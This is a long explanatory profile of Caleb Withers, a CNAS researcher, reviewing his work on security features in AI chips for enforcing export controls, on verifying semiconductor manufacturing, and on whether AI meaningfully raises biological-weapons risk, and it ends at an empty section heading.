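# Caleb Withers: career and research on AI and national security at CNAS

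## From New Zealand government to CNAS

Caleb Withers is a policy researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, D.C., where he studies artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. He trained and began his career in New Zealand. He is known for reports on security features in AI chips, on AI and biological weapons, and on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. In 2026 he also wrote about AI agents. Colleagues co-wrote much of this work.

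Withers studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that led the field in 2023 is far from the frontier today. Withers has used the term a little more loosely. In a discussion with Kevin Frazier on Scaling Laws, a podcast about AI and law, he said he meant large foundation models, which developers train on huge quantities of data, much of it text from the internet (Frazier and Withers, 2025, *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI*). He gave the models behind ChatGPT as the example: "pretty powerful, pretty general purpose, moving pretty fast". By that definition, an older model might still count if it was large and general. CNAS researchers had linked foundation models to the frontier in 2023, when they advised the White House on general-purpose foundation models "at the frontier of capabilities and risks", according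 to CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a round-up of the think tank's work on AI. The looser usage is harmless in conversation, but in a law the definition would decide which developers had to comply.

Withers also put what he called "a little asterisk" on the common name for these systems, large language models. Many of them now take in images and operate computers, but the word "language" may lead people to expect little more than help with English text. A model that can operate a computer can serve as an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out actions with little human supervision. In one common design Withers described, the agent takes a screenshot and then chooses where to click, so nobody has to write separate instructions for each piece of software. An agent that can click anywhere and type anything can do almost anything its user can, which creates a security problem.

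### Education and government work

Withers has a bachelor of commerce in economics and information systems from Victoria University of Wellington and a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown University, where he concentrated in technology and security. Before joining CNAS, he was a policy analyst for "a variety of New Zealand government departments", according to his CNAS biography, *Caleb Withers*. CNAS does not name the departments or give dates for the posts or degrees, so it is unclear how long he worked in government or whether any of that work concerned technology.

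Withers does not seem to have explained publicly how he came to work on AI. In December 2025, Michael Morgenstern interviewed him on The Cyber Circuit, an online interview series. The published summary, Insight Jam's *AI Is Changing Everything CISCOs Need to Know* (2025), presents his New Zealand background as the source of "a unique perspective" on the subject but does not explain his change of field. Frazier, who interviewed him nine days earlier, kept to cybersecurity and did not ask about the change. Withers's degree in economics and information systems is useful preparation for writing about the cost of running AI models, but it does not show why he chose to do so.

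### CNAS and its AI initiative

CNAS is a nonprofit think tank that describes its research as independent and non-partisan. It states on its *Donate to the Center for a New American Security* page that it takes no institutional positions on policy, so recommendations by Withers and his co-authors are their own rather than CNAS's.

The Technology and National Security Program, where Withers works, aims to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China" in emerging technologies, according to CNAS's *Technology & National Security* page. These include AI, biotechnology, communications networks and quantum science. Staff publish analysis and recommendations, and they bring technologists and officials together. Because of the programme's purpose and its readers, who are mostly in the US government, its proposals have to make sense as ways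 of protecting American interests. The programme also has ties to the industry it studies through its adjunct fellows, who are outside affiliates and include Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at the AI company Anthropic.

Much of Withers's work belongs to a project that runs across several CNAS programmes. CNAS launched it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, as a multi-year project on "artificial intelligence safety and stability" (CNAS, 2022). CNAS was concerned that AI systems can fail in unexpected ways, which is dangerous in military use. It was also concerned that one country's hasty adoption of unreliable systems can make others less safe, because armed forces react to one another. Paul Scharre, then CNAS's director of studies, called the technology "powerful but brittle". The project aimed to study how to prevent catastrophic AI failures and how the Defense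 Department could make sure its AI was trustworthy. It also covered what CNAS called compute governance.

In AI, "compute" means computing power, and compute policy is government policy on the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. It appeals to Washington because developers of the most capable models need vast numbers of specialised chips, which are physical goods and so easier to restrict than software. The main tool so far has been export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, including advanced AI chips. These controls depend on enforcement, as Tim Fist, Jordan Schneider and Lennart Heim argued in a 2023 article on Chinese firms' evasion of them, which CNAS included in its round-up. They proposed a chip inspection programme, steps to secure cloud services (through which a customer can rent chips without importing them), and more money for the Bureau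 of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers the controls. Withers's first major report, on chips that could themselves help enforce such rules, started from the same enforcement problem.

By December 2025 the project had changed its name to AI Security and Stability and broadened its scope. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* page, it now covers dangerous capabilities in cyber operations and biological weapons, the possible loss of control over AI agents, Chinese decision-making on AI, and the use of American economic policy to shape where AI spreads. The page includes Withers's reports on chips, biology and cyberattack. Other people have done most of the work on testing military AI, which was central to the 2022 announcement.

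The project's only funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI. It funded the launch and has continued to fund the project since renaming itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Readers may reasonably bear in mind that the funder already took such risks seriously, though this doesn't affect whether a particular claim about chips or viruses is right. CNAS also runs a separate project with a similar title, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, which has its own page and concerns AI's effects on global power and the character of war.

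### Posts since 2023

Withers was a research assistant at CNAS by 23 May 2023, when the technology journalist John P. Mello Jr. (2023) quoted him in *ChatGPT's Arrival on iPhone Sparks Reprise of Privacy Concerns*. His comments had little to do with national security. He explained that if people type their names and workplaces into ChatGPT, the data will not be anonymous, and suggested that users ask themselves before typing, "Is this something I would say to an OpenAI employee?"

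He later became a research associate. Frazier introduced him by that title in December 2025, and he still held it in May 2026. By 1 December 2026, CNAS listed him as an AI Policy Researcher. His colleague Ben Hayum, a research assistant in May, had the same new title by December, so the change may reflect a renaming of posts more than a promotion for Withers. All of these posts rank below fellow, but Withers was the sole author of the 2025 cyber report, which Frazier assigned to law students.

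The team around him has since grown. In December 2025, CNAS announced three appointments to its AI work, including Daniel Remler, who had led AI policy in the State Department's office for emerging technology, and James Sanders, who had studied trends in AI capabilities at the research organisation Epoch AI (CNAS, 2025).

### "The Time to Regulate AI Is Now"

Withers published an early commentary, *The Time to Regulate AI Is Now*, in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. CNAS dates it 10 June 2023, which is consistent with its reference to "last month's" Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI oversight, held on 16 May.

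Withers opens the article by describing unusually broad agreement about AI. Democrats and Republicans at the hearing seemed ready to act, as did the witnesses, who came from long-established IBM and the newer OpenAI, along with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of inflated claims about AI. Microsoft and Google soon published overlapping policy recommendations. A long list of scientists and executives then signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Withers took this as a sign that policymakers might be prepared to regulate a technology whose frontier was advancing quickly.

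Agreement of this kind is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can agree that there should be rules and still want incompatible ones. A large company may also welcome rules that a smaller rival cannot afford to follow. Withers addressed the worry about large companies, writing that policymakers should be "under no illusion" that a light touch would prevent "a degree of concentration at AI's frontier". If a government avoided regulation in order to protect competition, it might still end up with a few dominant companies and no rules for them.

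Scharre gave a reason to expect this in a *Foreign Policy* article from the same period, which appears in CNAS's round-up. He wrote that large models were concentrating power in the companies that could pay for the hardware to train them. But he thought that in the long run AI might either stay in a few hands, as nuclear weapons did, or spread as widely as smartphones. Withers's wording is also careful. His point rebuts the claim that leaving AI alone would keep the market open, but it doesn't show that regulation wouldn't harm competition. Even if some concentration is unavoidable, badly designed rules could add to it.

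Washington's next step was milder than the headline called for. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from leading AI companies. By December 2025 Withers sounded more cautious about timing. Asked about policy on AI and cyberattack, he told Frazier that people had made fairly reasonable arguments that federal regulation of AI systems for those risks "might be a bit premature", since legislators who moved too quickly might get the shape of the rules wrong. But he also thought it would be no good to wait for AI to transform cybersecurity and then take five years to legislate. He proposed testing what models can do, deciding in advance which results would justify action, and having a plan ready. He still treated the issue as urgent, but his emphasis had moved from passing rules to being ready to pass them. This doesn't amount to a reversal, because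 the 2023 article was about frontier AI in general and the 2025 remarks were about one kind of risk.

### Collaborators

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Withers wrote the January 2024 chip report. Fist, now a senior adjunct fellow at CNAS, was already publishing on chip smuggling and the regulation of frontier AI in 2023. Bill Drexel wrote about China and the risk of AI catastrophe as a CNAS researcher that same year. In 2024, he and Withers wrote *Catalyzing Crisis*, on AI and catastrophe in general, and the report on biological weapons.

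Like Withers, Janet Egan has worked for a government outside the United States. She came to CNAS from the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, where she was a director. She specialises in compute policy, and was deputy director of the technology programme when she, Spencer Michaels and Withers wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), which argues that managing AI risks supports American leadership. She has since become an adjunct senior fellow. Ben Hayum has more technical training. According to CNAS's *Ben Hayum* page, he was a doctoral student in computer science, working on AI security and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and he founded a student group on AI safety in Wisconsin. Hayum, Egan and Withers wrote a March 2026 submission to the US government on AI agents.

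Scharre is now CNAS's executive vice president and has spoken publicly for the AI project since its launch, but he is not an author of any of Withers's main reports. The March 2026 submission thanks him for feedback, which makes him a reviewer of that document. As a senior executive, he may have had some say over Withers's work, but Vivek Chilukuri directs Withers's programme, and there is no public evidence that Scharre supervised Withers directly.

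## Governing AI through chips: the January 2024 report and later work

In January 2024, Withers and two co-authors, Onni Aarne and Tim Fist, published a CNAS report on regulating AI through chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) introduced the idea of on-chip governance, the use of security features built into AI chips to enforce or verify rules on their use. CNAS (2024) released it with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Aarne was a consultant. The authors worried about mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons, but they found a more modest near-term use, enforcing export controls, especially promising.

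### Why export controls were not enough

"Secure, Governable Chips" calls existing export controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution". It argues that controls must be far-reaching to be effective, but that such controls cost American chipmakers sales, encourage foreign buyers to find suppliers outside the United States, and may alienate partner governments and commercial AI developers. They are also hard to enforce. Smugglers were already moving AI chips when the report appeared, and it says the trade could grow significantly.

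An export licence does little to control a chip after it is sold. In the engineering review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) points out that export controls assume officials can confirm who is using a chip and detect diversion through third countries. The controls don't give officials the means to do either.

Aarne, Fist and Withers hoped that on-chip governance would provide some of those means, letting Washington target its controls at particular users and uses. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues give an example in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). If chips are reaching China through a third country, the United States can extend its controls to that country. With reliable reports of each chip's location, it could instead keep allowing sales there and deactivate any chips found in China. But they warn that governments might need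 extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before rolling back existing controls, and would probably still want other defences. American chipmakers could therefore face new obligations in addition to the existing ones.

### How a chip could enforce a rule

Much of the technology is already in use. Security hardware in iPhones keeps out unauthorised apps, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia's AI training chips also already came with secure cryptographic modules, according to a Wired article that CNAS (2024) excerpted later that month. Wired also described a demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed restricting use of the chip itself.

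The report proposed using these features for verification and operating licences. Verification lets a chip's user prove something about what the chip is doing, such as how much computation went into a training run. It relies on a Trusted Execution Environment, a protected part of the chip that only approved programs can interact with. Remote attestation then lets someone elsewhere check the claim. In a typical design, the chip measures the software it is running and signs the measurement with a secret key that never leaves the chip. A manufacturer or regulator checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. The user cannot easily fake the result and does not have to hand over any code or data.

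An operating licence adds enforcement, because the chip would stop working without a current digital key. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the key periodically, much as software companies do for some products.

In the design the authors sketched, every high-performance data centre AI chip carries a hardened security module. The module checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, is genuine and up to date. It also checks for an operating licence where the rules require one. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip. Owners would thus have to install updates that fix security flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats preventing owners from reinstalling old firmware as critical, because they could otherwise undo a change in the rules.

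Existing chips mostly lack resistance to tampering. Manufacturers do not usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes making chips tamper-evident as the next step, so that any interference would leave indelible traces. Later generations would move towards being tamper-proof, so that interference would fail. Tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but it does little against an owner who refuses inspections or does not mind being caught. The report therefore considers covertly and openly adversarial settings separately, along with a minimally adversarial one.

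### An export licence from start to finish

In the main near-term use the report describes, an American firm has permission to sell AI chips to a data centre in a country from which chips often reach China. The firm installs firmware that ties each chip's operating licence to the terms of the export licence. The chips run normally, and the manufacturer renews their operating licences as long as the buyer keeps to those terms.

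If the buyer secretly sells some of the chips to a company in China, an inspector finds them missing and the manufacturer stops renewing their keys. The chips stop working when their current keys expire. The security module has to defeat any attempt by the new owner to forge a key, restore older firmware or attack the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* suggested starting with a firmware-only version, as an extra precaution for chips that firms already planned to export to high-risk destinations.

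Someone would still have to notice that chips were missing, and *Secure, Governable Chips* accepts that the system would need a way to track ownership, and inspections in some places. If keys were renewed yearly, a smuggler could get months of use from a chip, but daily renewal would leave honest customers exposed to any fault in the renewal system.

The report also described later uses, such as letting AI developers credibly report large training runs. A White House executive order of October 2023 required such reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a future law or treaty could still need this ability. The technology for it is less mature. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track the operations they perform, but according to Ansari, these are debugging tools built by Nvidia's engineers and would be the weakest option against someone trying to cheat.

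### Recommendations and timetable

*Secure, Governable Chips* recommended that the White House set up a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to get on-chip mechanisms into all export-controlled data centre AI chips. The institute would also coordinate research outside the chip companies, for example on tamper-proof enclosures.

Chipmakers would do most of the development, and the report recommended that the Commerce Department reward them with "advance export market commitments". A firm that built in a specified set of security features would receive a promise about its future access to foreign markets. Governments have used similar commitments to encourage vaccine development, guaranteeing a market for a successful product. The chip commitments would need no public money, since the reward would be sales that export restrictions might otherwise prevent.

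The Commerce Department would also grant licences for different destinations according to how secure a chip was. The Department of Homeland Security would invite outsiders to look for flaws, and a public prize for breaking the security of existing AI chips could come first. The State and Commerce Departments would work on common standards with allies, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which are important to the supply chain.

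One suggested reward was to relax the "presumption of denial" for lower-risk customers in China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the US government has since moved to case-by-case review for a class of chips just below the frontier. Shipments to China may not exceed 50 per cent of equivalent shipments to American users, and exporters face stricter rules on checking their customers. A chipmaker that can already win these licences has less reason to redesign its products to earn them.

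*Secure, Governable Chips* estimates that leading firms could achieve the necessary hardware security with between 18 months and four years of work. Ansari also cites the report's estimate that the chips would take a further four years to become sufficiently widespread. Together, these estimates mean that if firms had started in January 2024, the system would be widely in place between mid-2029 and early 2032. Yet the report also says the need for highly effective controls could become acute within several years, which could be before the chips are widespread. Ansari adds that the plan depends on a few allied countries dominating advanced chip production, and that the window for this is narrowing.

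### Objections and the chipmakers' position

Security is the hardest objection to answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), citing the CNAS report among others, found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice and called affordable protection suited to the most advanced AI chips an outstanding challenge. The H100 has a Trusted Execution Environment, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes its resistance to attackers as unclear.

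Aarne, Fist and Withers did not dispute the weakness. They proposed testing the mechanisms heavily and relying on them first where attacks were least likely. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, backed by inspections like those for nuclear materials, is the right standard anyway. That is reasonable for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it helps less with smuggled chips, because whoever holds them will not let inspectors check the seals.

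With a single security module, attackers also need to defeat only that module. Ansari describes an alternative from the researcher James Petrie that would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to disable essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each would use fewer than 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. The drawback is that the blocks would have no common protective enclosure.

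The January 2024 report rejected secret monitoring and back doors. Verification would reveal an agreed fact and keep the rest of the user's data private, and the mechanisms would apply mainly to data centre chips, which few people own. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, but they warn that careless design could help governments spy on citizens or expose companies' trade secrets. A December follow-up by CNAS (2024) acknowledged that such mechanisms could be good or bad, and gave Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a good example.

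Another concern about operating licences is that whoever issues the keys can shut down somebody else's computers, which foreign customers may not accept. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, discusses the risk that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will come to associate American chips with enforcement and turn to suppliers in countries such as France or Israel. China has already objected to suspected back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip, and its internet regulator summoned the company over them in July 2025.

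Withers and his co-authors argued that far-reaching export controls also drive customers away, and that on-chip mechanisms could make those controls less necessary. This argument should persuade a buyer who would otherwise get no chips, but it is weak for one who can already buy them without a licence key.

The full system could cover only chips sold in the future, because only chips with the proposed module would force owners to install updates. A firmware update could add an early form of operating licence to some chips already sold, but an owner who intends to break the rules could decline to install it.

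The chip industry has publicly opposed a mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account calls for some caution. Even if he is right, reporting a chip's location is a much smaller task than making the chip tamper-proof.

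Chipmakers have voluntarily adopted some of the technology needed to govern AI through chips, including the H100's protected environment, which can keep a customer's code and data private. Buyers have their own reasons to want that privacy, but a feature that lets someone else disable the chip will be harder to sell without a law or a reward.

### Chip-security legislation in late 2026

The bill Foster co-sponsored, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. It focuses on locating chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls. In one common method, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond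 means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily cause anyone to add a security feature to a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes and criticises the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for the exported chips the Act covers. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable with techniques available when the Act became law. Software or hardware could qualify, but so could periodic audits at the buyer's premises. An audit or a location signal would not disable a smuggled chip, whereas the 2024 report's operating licence would.

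Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits would give owners time to hide evidence, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The wording does not seem to rule out surprise visits, so a lot would depend on how Commerce used its discretion.

In November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. His support improved the bills' chances, but negotiators were still working on the defence bill, whose final text was due that month.

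### Imports and data centres

In May 2025, Withers and his CNAS colleague Geoffrey Gertz responded to a Commerce Department investigation of semiconductor imports under Section 232, a trade law that allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. In CNAS's *Semiconductor Imports and U.S. National Security* (2025), they argued that imports help national security by giving the defence industry chips at competitive prices, but that relying on them creates vulnerabilities, particularly as China's role in the supply chain grows. They recommended an agreement with like-minded countries to create a market of trusted suppliers, large enough to sustain competition and research. They also wanted the government to learn more about who supplies whom, since a trade measure based on poor information can have unintended effects.

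Gertz and Withers were wary of anything that would raise chip prices in the United States. Higher prices could slow the construction of data centres and make the country a less attractive place to train and run AI. They would also hurt defence manufacturers, which depend on ordinary commercial chips. The 2024 report had similarly argued that export policies intended to protect America's lead can damage the companies that provide it.

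A week earlier, on 20 May, CNAS had published *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a paper on building data centres on federal land. Its published summary names no authors, so Withers's involvement is unconfirmed. The paper responds to a request for information from the Department of Energy, which had identified 16 potential sites in April, according to its *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025). The paper supports the plan because a shortage of energy and slow permits could push developers to build abroad. It also recommends clear guidance to prevent repetitive environmental reviews, and security beyond normal commercial standards, since data centres will become targets for theft and sabotage. In July, the energy secretary chose four of the sites, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

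### Verifying how chips are made

Withers returned to chip security in April 2026. The 2024 report was mainly about controlling a chip's owner, whereas in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Aytunc Ilhan, Withers, Harrison Gietz and Ben Harack examine whether anyone can trust the chip itself. They note that complex production and a concentrated supply chain make this difficult to check. China's complaint about the H20 illustrates the problem, since a buyer who suspects a back door can't easily check for one and an innocent manufacturer can't easily prove there isn't one. Rival governments would face the same problem if they relied on chips to verify an agreement on AI.

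The paper starts with a threat model, an account of where attackers could interfere, from design through manufacturing, and which attacks would do the most damage. An attacker might hide a malicious circuit in the design or alter the chip at the factory. Checking the design files cannot reveal a change made later at the factory. Comparing the finished chip with its design might reveal that change, but not a corrupted design, because the chip would match it. Taking a chip apart layer by layer destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample and have to assume that the others are the same.

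Ilhan and colleagues evaluated the existing countermeasures and concluded that none is enough on its own. They recommend several layers of protection, with the strongest assurance for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would matter most. A security module that enforces export controls would presumably be a high priority.

Chip companies are secretive about their methods, so the authors propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share data without exposing confidential information. They hope even geopolitical competitors could use the resulting checks. For this to work, chipmakers would have to let outsiders into some of their most closely guarded operations, and the United States and China would have to agree on who counted as neutral.

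## AI and biological weapons: the August 2024 report

New biological weapons were among the dangers that worried Withers and his co-authors in the chip report. He and Bill Drexel took up the subject in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* in August 2024, wanting to know whether some alarming claims were true. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Congress in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, feared there was only a "small window" before AI transformed what bioterrorists could do. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said AI-made bioweapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity".

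### States, terrorists and accidents

They began with the history of biological weapons and accidents, and treated states, non-state actors and accidents separately because the record differs for each.

States have had the largest biological weapons programmes, including an enormous Soviet one, and the US State Department has concerns about the possible capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. But these weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and can endanger the attacker's own troops and population. Drexel and Withers therefore thought states were unlikely to mount a large biological attack in the near term.

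Terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone attackers have been more willing to attempt biological attacks, but have had limited success because biological agents are hard to make and use. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group whose repeated attempts in the 1990s failed. It had fewer than two dozen technical members, whereas the American biological weapons programme in the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. Although the group's failure is reassuring, it is worrying that the number of people needed to get that far has fallen.

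Drexel and Withers thought policymakers had paid too little attention to accidents by well-meaning scientists. High-risk laboratories and dangerous incidents were both becoming more common, and they acknowledged that COVID-19 might have been one of those incidents. AI could add to this risk. Automated laboratories might fail in the ways other complex automated systems do, and competition between companies or countries might lead them to put speed ahead of safety. Drexel and Withers were especially concerned about China.

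Past attacks failed because of real barriers, but that doesn't mean the barriers will last. Drexel and Withers accepted that gene editing, DNA synthesis and other advances were already changing the risks without AI. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert used their distinction between states and non-state actors to argue that terrorist groups deserved more attention.

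### Why AI's contribution was marginal

Drexel and Withers concluded that AI could in theory make biological catastrophes much more likely and more destructive, but that its effects so far had been marginal. They cited early studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, in which people with access to leading models did not do significantly better than people using ordinary internet search. These studies were small, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

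The studies also tested only information and planning, which are part of what an attacker needs. Drexel and Withers thought people often underestimated the practical difficulties that remain. They considered the capabilities needed for more extreme threats, such as viruses aimed at particular genetic groups, to be speculative, and doubted whether scientists could solve all the technical problems.

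This was a fairly common view at the time. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), published ten days later, reported that experts from OpenAI, RAND and elsewhere did not think current language models increased the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. Biosecurity experts were still asking governments for new rules on AI in biology. Drexel and Withers also wanted action before the danger was proven. When CNAS (2024) announced their report, it called the threat "largely speculative" but said existing safeguards already needed significant updates.

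### Four capabilities to watch

Drexel and Withers called it "a fool's errand" to predict exactly how and when the risks would develop. Instead, they named four capabilities for policymakers to monitor. Withers used capability warnings similarly in his 2025 cyber report.

Drexel and Withers were concerned about foundation models that could give effective instructions for advanced experiments. They were particularly concerned about models that could help users work out why an experiment had failed, because non-state attackers have usually lacked that knowledge. They also pointed to progress in laboratory automation and in cloud labs, which run experiments for customers, because both could reduce the need for practical skill. Instructions and automated or outsourced lab work would help an attacker more together than separately, because good instructions are more useful when a machine or someone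 else can carry them out.

The remaining capabilities concern how destructive a weapon could be. Research into genetic susceptibility to disease has medical value, but it might in theory help a state target a particular population. Precision engineering of viruses might in theory make them more transmissible and lethal. The report's reassurance about states depends on biological weapons being hard to control, so progress in either field would weaken it.

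Much of the concern about engineered viruses centers on biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, genes or organisms. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that using these tools to create new self-replicating agents with epidemic potential was challenging at every phase, from design to testing. This finding supports the decision to put viral engineering on a watch list instead of treating it as a present danger.

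### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public test of whether AI instructions help novices came after the report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus, and the staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

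Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, and its members generally got further through the steps. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

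The overall result fits the word "marginal", but the faster progress with cells is an example of AI shortening the cycle of trial and error, as Drexel and Withers feared. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users' trust in the models fell over the weeks.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But it tested novices with models from mid-2025. Trained scientists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, might benefit more. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do.

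### Anthropic's risk thresholds

AI developers had become more worried by then. According to CSIS, OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent, as a precaution, as highly capable in biology.

A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, as meeting this threshold and uses automated filters to block such help. This is a precaution, and it does not prove that a novice could build a weapon with Haiku. Still, it is hard to call AI's potential contribution marginal when a leading developer takes this precaution with a small model.

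A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty", and on Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

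Anthropic also changed the threshold's wording during 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new test sounds harder to meet, so decisions made before and after the change are hard to compare. Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce the evidence, since it depends heavily on tests run with people, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out.

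Trained users may already be a more pressing concern than novices like those in Hong's trial. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The five cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon, because research that could support one may have an innocent purpose.

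### Did the report understate or overstate the risk?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that safety assessors have underestimated the danger by wrongly assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through experience and struggle to put into words. If they are right, written instructions could take an attacker much further than Drexel and Withers supposed. In a later version for RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

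Chemistry is an imperfect guide to biology because living material adds its own problems. But Hong's trial gives Brent and McKelvey some support. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. Very few participants completed the core tasks, however, so tacit knowledge seems to matter a good deal for some steps and less than experts thought for others.

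The opposing case is that each step towards a weapon is a separate obstacle, and AI helps with only some of them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research by a team from several universities and AI companies, essentially concluded that current language models and biological tools posed no "immediate risk", according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* identifies three technical barriers that make a lone attacker very unlikely to engineer a virus and start an epidemic. Sceptics can add that no major attack has followed decades of warnings.

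This is a good argument against equating a high test score with the ability to make a weapon. It is weaker as a forecast, because the obstacles could shrink. The review is also two years old, and by July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) said that language models could give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. "Marginal" was a reasonable description of the evidence in August 2024, but by December 2026 it would be too reassuring, at least about trained users, although nobody has shown that AI lets novices make biological weapons.

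### The recommendations and what became of them

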